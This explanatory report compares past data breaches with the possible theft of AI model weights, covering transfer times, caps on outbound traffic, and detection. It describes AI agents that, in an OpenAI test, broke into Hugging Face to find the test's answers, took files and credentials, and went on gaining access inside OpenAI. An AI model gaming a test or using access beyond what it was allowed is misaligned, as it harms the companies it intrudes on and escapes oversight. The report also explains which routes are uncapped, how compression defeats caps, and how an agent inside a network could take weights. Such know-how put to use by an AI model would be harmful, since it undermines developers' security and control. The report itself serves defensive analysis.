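The same hacker had also taken land-registry data between 27 July and 8 August, through a portal for outside professionals. ANSSI traces this theft to a compromised computer at a private land surveyor's firm. The data covered nearly 435,000 households, according to The Hacker News' *French Tax Data Theft Using Stolen Staff Passwords Went Undetected* (2026). Over 13 days, that averages more than 33,000 households a day, far more than a surveyor would normally need to look up. Nobody noticed until the hacker announced this theft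 too.

In August the ministry responsible for the DGFIP blamed the "sophistication of the attack" for its failure to notice the theft of the tax data. ANSSI later concluded that the attack was unsophisticated and had exploited weak logins, poorly separated networks and gaps in monitoring.

ANSSI says the DGFIP's plan includes wider monitoring and limits on how much data users can access in each application. These limits would cap records rather than bytes. The hacker had several dozen stolen passwords, so a limit on each account would slow a theft without stopping it. At 500 taxpayers per account per day, for example, a hacker with 40 stolen accounts would need nearly 18 days to copy 353,000 records. A limit might sometimes delay an employee with a large but legitimate task, but it would probably disrupt less work than the DGFIP's emergency response, which cut staff and partners off from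 the portal and significantly affected their services.

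## What these cases say about stealing AI model weights

The French tax records were probably smaller than a gigabyte. The weights of a leading AI model are hundreds or thousands of times larger, and a thief would need nearly all of them. People who study weight theft therefore disagree about whether past data thefts are useful for estimating how a theft of weights is likely to go.

### How big the files are

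Leading American developers generally don't publish the sizes of their best models, so the closest available comparison is with open-weight models, which anyone can download. The largest released in 2026 appears to be Kimi K3, from the Beijing startup Moonshot AI. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, the individual numbers that make up the weights (Lv, 2026, *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*). DeepSeek-V4-Pro, another Chinese model, has 1.6 trillion parameters and takes up 865 GB (4o4-ai, *DeepSeek V4 almost on the frontier a fraction of the price*). In October, the French company Mistral released Large 4, which has one trillion parameters (Stanciuc, 2026, *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*).

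The size of a model file depends on how many bytes each parameter takes up. DeepSeek-V4-Pro averages about 0.54 bytes per parameter. Kimi K3 would be about 1.5 TB at that average and 5.6 TB at two bytes per parameter, another common format. The table shows how long it would take to send each model at the average rates of two earlier thefts, 90 Mbit/s on the main day of the Capita theft and 2 Mbit/s in APT1's largest theft.

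| Model | Parameters | Size | Time at 90 Mbit/s | Time at 2 Mbit/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 4 | 1 trillion | 0.54 to 2 TB, calculated | 13 hours to 2 days | 25 to 93 days |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | 865 GB | 21 hours | 40 days |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 1.5 to 5.6 TB, calculated | 1.6 to 6 days | 70 to 259 days |

Thieves have stolen this much data before. Capita lost about 975 GB, more than the whole of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and APT1's largest theft, at 6.5 TB, exceeds the higher figure for Kimi K3. But those two thefts are at the top of the range; the British Library lost 440 GB and SK Telecom less than 10 GB. The closed American models could be larger or smaller than the two models used here as substitutes, since developers want their models to be capable but also cheap to run.

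### Why the record might apply

Several of the victims had money, expert staff and strong reasons to be careful. The CIA lost at least 180 GB of hacking tools and learned of the theft from WikiLeaks about a year later. The NSA's traffic alerts missed Snowden because moving data was part of his job. AI developers also employ people who move very large files.

Some victims also had safeguards that should have helped, but Equifax's inspection device had an expired certificate, and Capita's staff took 58 hours to act on an early alert. A developer could announce excellent safeguards without anyone having noticed that one of them is broken.

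None of the victims is known to have discovered the theft through an automatic alarm on the volume of outgoing data. Such alarms may have caught thefts that went unreported, but these cases are no evidence that one would protect a model's weights.

### Why weights might be different

Most of the victims seem to have had no limit on how much data could leave, and none is known to have had one on the machine that held the stolen files. Their losses are evidence of what happens without such a limit. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, credit Greenblatt with a 2024 proposal to limit uploads from the servers that run a language model to the minimum that customers need. That limit can be tighter than one on an office network, where staff send all sorts of files, because a server that answers customers' questions mostly sends text, which takes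 up little space.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a developer's servers send customers 100 GB of text a day and the developer caps all outgoing data at 120 GB a day. A thief who controlled every server could use only the spare 20 GB, so taking 1.5 TB would take 75 days. Going faster would mean holding back customers' answers, and they would complain. If the developer compressed its answers to a quarter of their size and lowered the cap to 30 GB, the spare capacity would fall to 5 GB a day and the theft would take 300 days. The method works best when the weights are large compared with the total text the model sends out. A model that produces video would need a much looser cap.

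A longer theft gives the victim more chances to discover it. Brown and colleagues assume a fixed chance of detection each day, *p*, which makes the chance of remaining undetected for *T* days:

chance of remaining undetected = (1 − *p*)^*T*

If *p* is 1%, a thief has a 47% chance of lasting 75 days but only a 5% chance of lasting 300.

Equifax staff spotted the attackers on the day the inspection device started working again, which is a reason to doubt the assumption that the chance of detection is the same every day. A thief might be caught on the first day if the alarm works, but might never be caught if it is broken. Slowing a theft down therefore helps most if staff regularly test the alarms during the extra time.

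A partial copy of a model's weights is also probably of little use to a thief, unlike a partial collection of source code or passport scans. Brown and colleagues assume this without testing it.

If so, the developer has to stop the transfer before the last essential part leaves, but doesn't have to detect the theft at once. Capita, Colonial Pipeline and the British Library all responded too late by that standard. Medibank's response probably ended the transfers, but only after up to seven weeks. Microsoft did best. It interrupted the Lapsus$ download, partly because the thieves had boasted about it.

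Weights are also easier to locate than most data that thieves take. A developer keeps them on a few known machines, so it can measure those machines' traffic separately instead of looking for a theft in the whole network's total.

But a thief also benefits from knowing where to look. The C-17 hackers said they had spent a year getting at the files, and only about 3% of the Equifax attackers' queries returned personal data. This searching gave the victims time and clues. A weight thief might need to search much less, so APT1's ten months are a poor guide to how long a weight theft would last.

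### The limits of a cap

A cap protects only the route it covers. A developer also has to move complete weights, for example from the computers that trained a model to the data centres that run it. The route for these transfers has to carry a terabyte or more in a reasonable time, so a cap set for customers' text would make it too slow to use. An intruder who reached such a route could find conditions closer to those at Capita than to those on the capped servers.

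Defenders of the proposal can reply that a developer needs to make these transfers much less often than it answers customers. It could limit them to approved destinations and require two people to authorise each one. These controls seem workable but could take a long time to put in place. The NSA planned similar ones after Snowden's leak and still hadn't finished making its planned improvements three years later.

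Brown and colleagues also found that a thief could make weights much smaller before moving them, so a cap that looks safe for the full-sized file may be too high.

Much of the disagreement is therefore about how completely a developer has closed off its outgoing routes, which outsiders usually can't check. For example, Anthropic has announced a limit on outbound traffic, but an outsider couldn't calculate how long a theft would take without knowing the size of the weights, the level of the limit and every route it doesn't cover.

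### Ding's copies of Google's files

Google engineer Linwei Ding committed one of the best-documented thefts from an AI developer. Between about May 2022 and April 2023, he uploaded more than 2,000 pages of confidential material from Google's network to his personal Google Cloud account, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty Of Economic Espionage*. The pages described Google's AI chips, the network cards that connect them and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer. The department doesn't list model weights among the stolen secrets.

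At the CIA task force's rate of 15.5 kilobytes a page, 2,000 pages would come to about 31 MB. Diagrams could make the files much larger, but even at 1 MB a page the total would be 2 GB, spread over most of a year. DeepSeek-V4-Pro is more than 400 times larger than 2 GB. The files also went to one of Google's own services, which would have been an ordinary destination for a Google employee's traffic.

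The original indictment charged Ding with four counts of trade secret theft, as Tucker (2024) reported in *Former Google engineer charged with stealing AI trade secrets for Chinese firms*. It alleged that copying material into new documents before uploading it helped him avoid immediate detection. Google noticed a separate upload in December 2023. According to the indictment, Ding gave an explanation and signed a statement that he had deleted any company material. Later that month, Google learned that he had presented himself to investors in Beijing as a company's chief executive. It then searched his past network activity and found the earlier uploads, about 19 months after the first and eight months after the last.

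As at Equifax, the logs contained the evidence, but nobody had a reason to check them. Ding's explanation also resembles the one Snowden gave a colleague who asked why his personal drive was so full. By the time Google searched the logs, Ding had downloaded the stolen files to his own computer.

In January 2026, a San Francisco jury took three hours to find Ding guilty of seven counts of trade secret theft and seven of economic espionage (Bloomberg Government, *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm*, 2026). In August, the judge acquitted him of espionage because the evidence couldn't prove that he knew or intended that the Chinese government would benefit (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge*, 2026). The theft convictions stand (The Next Web, *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand*).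 The acquittal concerned Ding's purpose, so it doesn't weaken the evidence of what he took. His sentence was one day short of a year in prison and nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, 2026).

### The spread of LLaMA

The best-known leak of model weights didn't require a break-in. In February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of four language models, and offered the weights to researchers who applied for access. About a week later, somebody posted a link on the forum 4chan that let anyone download them through BitTorrent, a system in which downloaders share pieces of a file with one another.

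The four models had about 117 billion parameters in total, which is about 235 GB at two bytes each. Meta had deliberately sent the files to outsiders, so even a perfect monitor on its own network would have recorded only permitted downloads. Meta couldn't recall the weights once strangers were sharing them. The leak is therefore good evidence that a developer can lose control of its weights through anyone who has a complete copy, but we can learn little from it about intruders.

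### What OpenAI's agents took from Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of AI agents, which are AI models that carry out long tasks with software tools. The agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets for other developers, to look for the answers to the test. Hugging Face's investigators recovered about 17,600 actions the agents took between 9 and 13 July, according to the company's timeline, quoted in Schneier (2026), *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*.

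According to OpenAI, the agents took a 16 MB archive, a 731 MB file, four private code repositories, credentials and some rows from private datasets. The archive and the file together would take about a minute to send at 100 Mbit/s. Hugging Face reported that the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets that seemed connected to the test. The two accounts are compatible because the repositories apparently held Hugging Face's own code.

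The agents also read an internal database, but network traffic records ruled out bulk extraction from it, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026). This is one of the few cases where traffic records helped set an upper limit on a loss. The CIA had no comparable records for Vault 7.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the company detected the intrusion when software that uses a language model to sort security alerts connected several signals that would have been easy to overlook separately. But noze's summary of the later timeline says several tools produced alerts during the attack and nobody connected them in time. Both accounts can be true if the software made the connection late. The agents did much of their work over a weekend, and Hugging Face has since changed its system so that a serious alert reaches someone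 within minutes on any day.

OpenAI's alert came on 19 July, six days after the agents' last recorded action at Hugging Face. It flagged unusual identity-related requests inside OpenAI's own systems, where agents had continued to gain access. The next day, OpenAI found evidence of a link to the Hugging Face breach. Alerts about suspicious behaviour started both investigations, and the stolen files were probably too small to trigger an alarm based on data volume.

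### No confirmed theft of frontier weights

As of early December 2026, no developer, court or government appears to have publicly confirmed that an intruder stole the weights of a frontier model, one of the most capable of its time. Intruders have taken less capable models. In October 2022 NovelAI, a small company that sells AI-written stories and AI-made images, reported a break-in, and files from its image models then circulated online. Companies sometimes also call it theft when someone copies a model's behaviour by collecting its answers and training another model on them, though no weights leave the developer's servers.

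The lack of a confirmed case is only weak evidence that frontier weights are safe. Breach notification laws mostly concern personal data, so a developer may not have to announce the theft of its weights. A government that stole a model could run it in private, with little chance of outsiders finding out. The lack of a confirmed case is better evidence against a public leak, because people would probably have recognised a published frontier model quickly, as they did LLaMA.

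### Which cases are closest

The table ranks the main cases by how closely they resemble the theft of frontier weights over a network. The order is a matter of judgement, and someone worried mainly about theft by employees would put Ding and Snowden near the top.

| Case | What is similar | What is different |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and Nvidia, 2022 | Thieves took valuable files from known places at technology companies | The published files were much smaller, and part of the code was still useful |
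| AT&T's call records, 2024 | One very large dataset, perhaps 500 GB to 5 TB, in a known place | A password was enough to get in, and part of the data was still useful |
| APT1's largest theft | A state group took 6.5 TB from one organisation | The group kept collecting for ten months |
| Capita, 2023 | About 975 GB left in little more than a day | The gang took assorted files from a company that was slow to answer alerts |
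| LLaMA, 2023 | The files were complete model weights | Meta had given them to outsiders |
| Snowden and Vault 7 | Insiders copied secret files in bulk | The data probably left on portable drives |
| Ding, 2022 to 2023 | An employee took an AI developer's secrets | The documents were probably no more than a few gigabytes |
| Hugging Face, 2026 | AI agents broke into an AI company | The agents wanted test answers and took little data |
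| Equifax and OPM | Patient intruders went unnoticed for months | The thieves took personal records, which are useful in small amounts |

None of these cases combines a file of about a terabyte, a thief who needs nearly all of it and a victim with a tight limit on outgoing data. The share of these victims who noticed in time would therefore be a misleading estimate of how often a theft of weights would be noticed in time.

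### Remote intruders, insiders and AI agents

For remote intruders, the evidence about access applies to model weights better than the evidence about transfer does. Outsiders with valid passwords stayed inside many kinds of organisation for weeks or months, and the size of a model's weights does not prevent that. The Capita theft suggests that such an intruder could take a terabyte in about a day if they found a route with no cap on outgoing data. None of the cases tested a capped route, so they can't establish how well a cap would work.

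It helps to estimate these steps separately. Suppose 20% of serious attempts reach the weights, half of those find an uncapped route, and 80% of those finish the transfer. The overall chance of success is then 8%. If the developer closes enough routes that only a tenth of the intruders who reach the weights find an uncapped one, the chance drops to 1.6%. These percentages are invented and leave out slow thefts through capped routes. Past cases provide some information about the first and last steps but almost none about the middle one, which changes the overall chance by a factor of five in this example.

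The size of the weights matters much less for insiders. At 100 megabytes a second, copying DeepSeek-V4-Pro to a portable drive would take about two and a half hours, and a cap on internet traffic wouldn't affect it. The cases also suggest that employees with legitimate access can copy files for months and explain it away to a suspicious colleague. But Manning and Snowden worked with large collections of files they needed to be able to open. Most of an AI developer's staff can use a model without being able to read its weights, so the developer can give far fewer people access to them.

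The Hugging Face breach is too little evidence for an estimate about AI agents. It does show that agents can break into a company's production systems and take chosen files within days, so a security team that leaves weekend alerts until Monday may be too late. To steal the same weights, an agent would have to move as many bytes as a human thief. But the agent might already be running inside the developer's network, in which case past break-ins by outsiders would be a poor guide to how the theft would start.

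Agents may also leave more evidence than human thieves do. Hugging Face reconstructed the attack partly from the agents' own logs, which held thousands of commands. A developer that runs its own agents can keep such logs and use software to scan them continuously, which could reveal preparations for a theft before any weights are taken.
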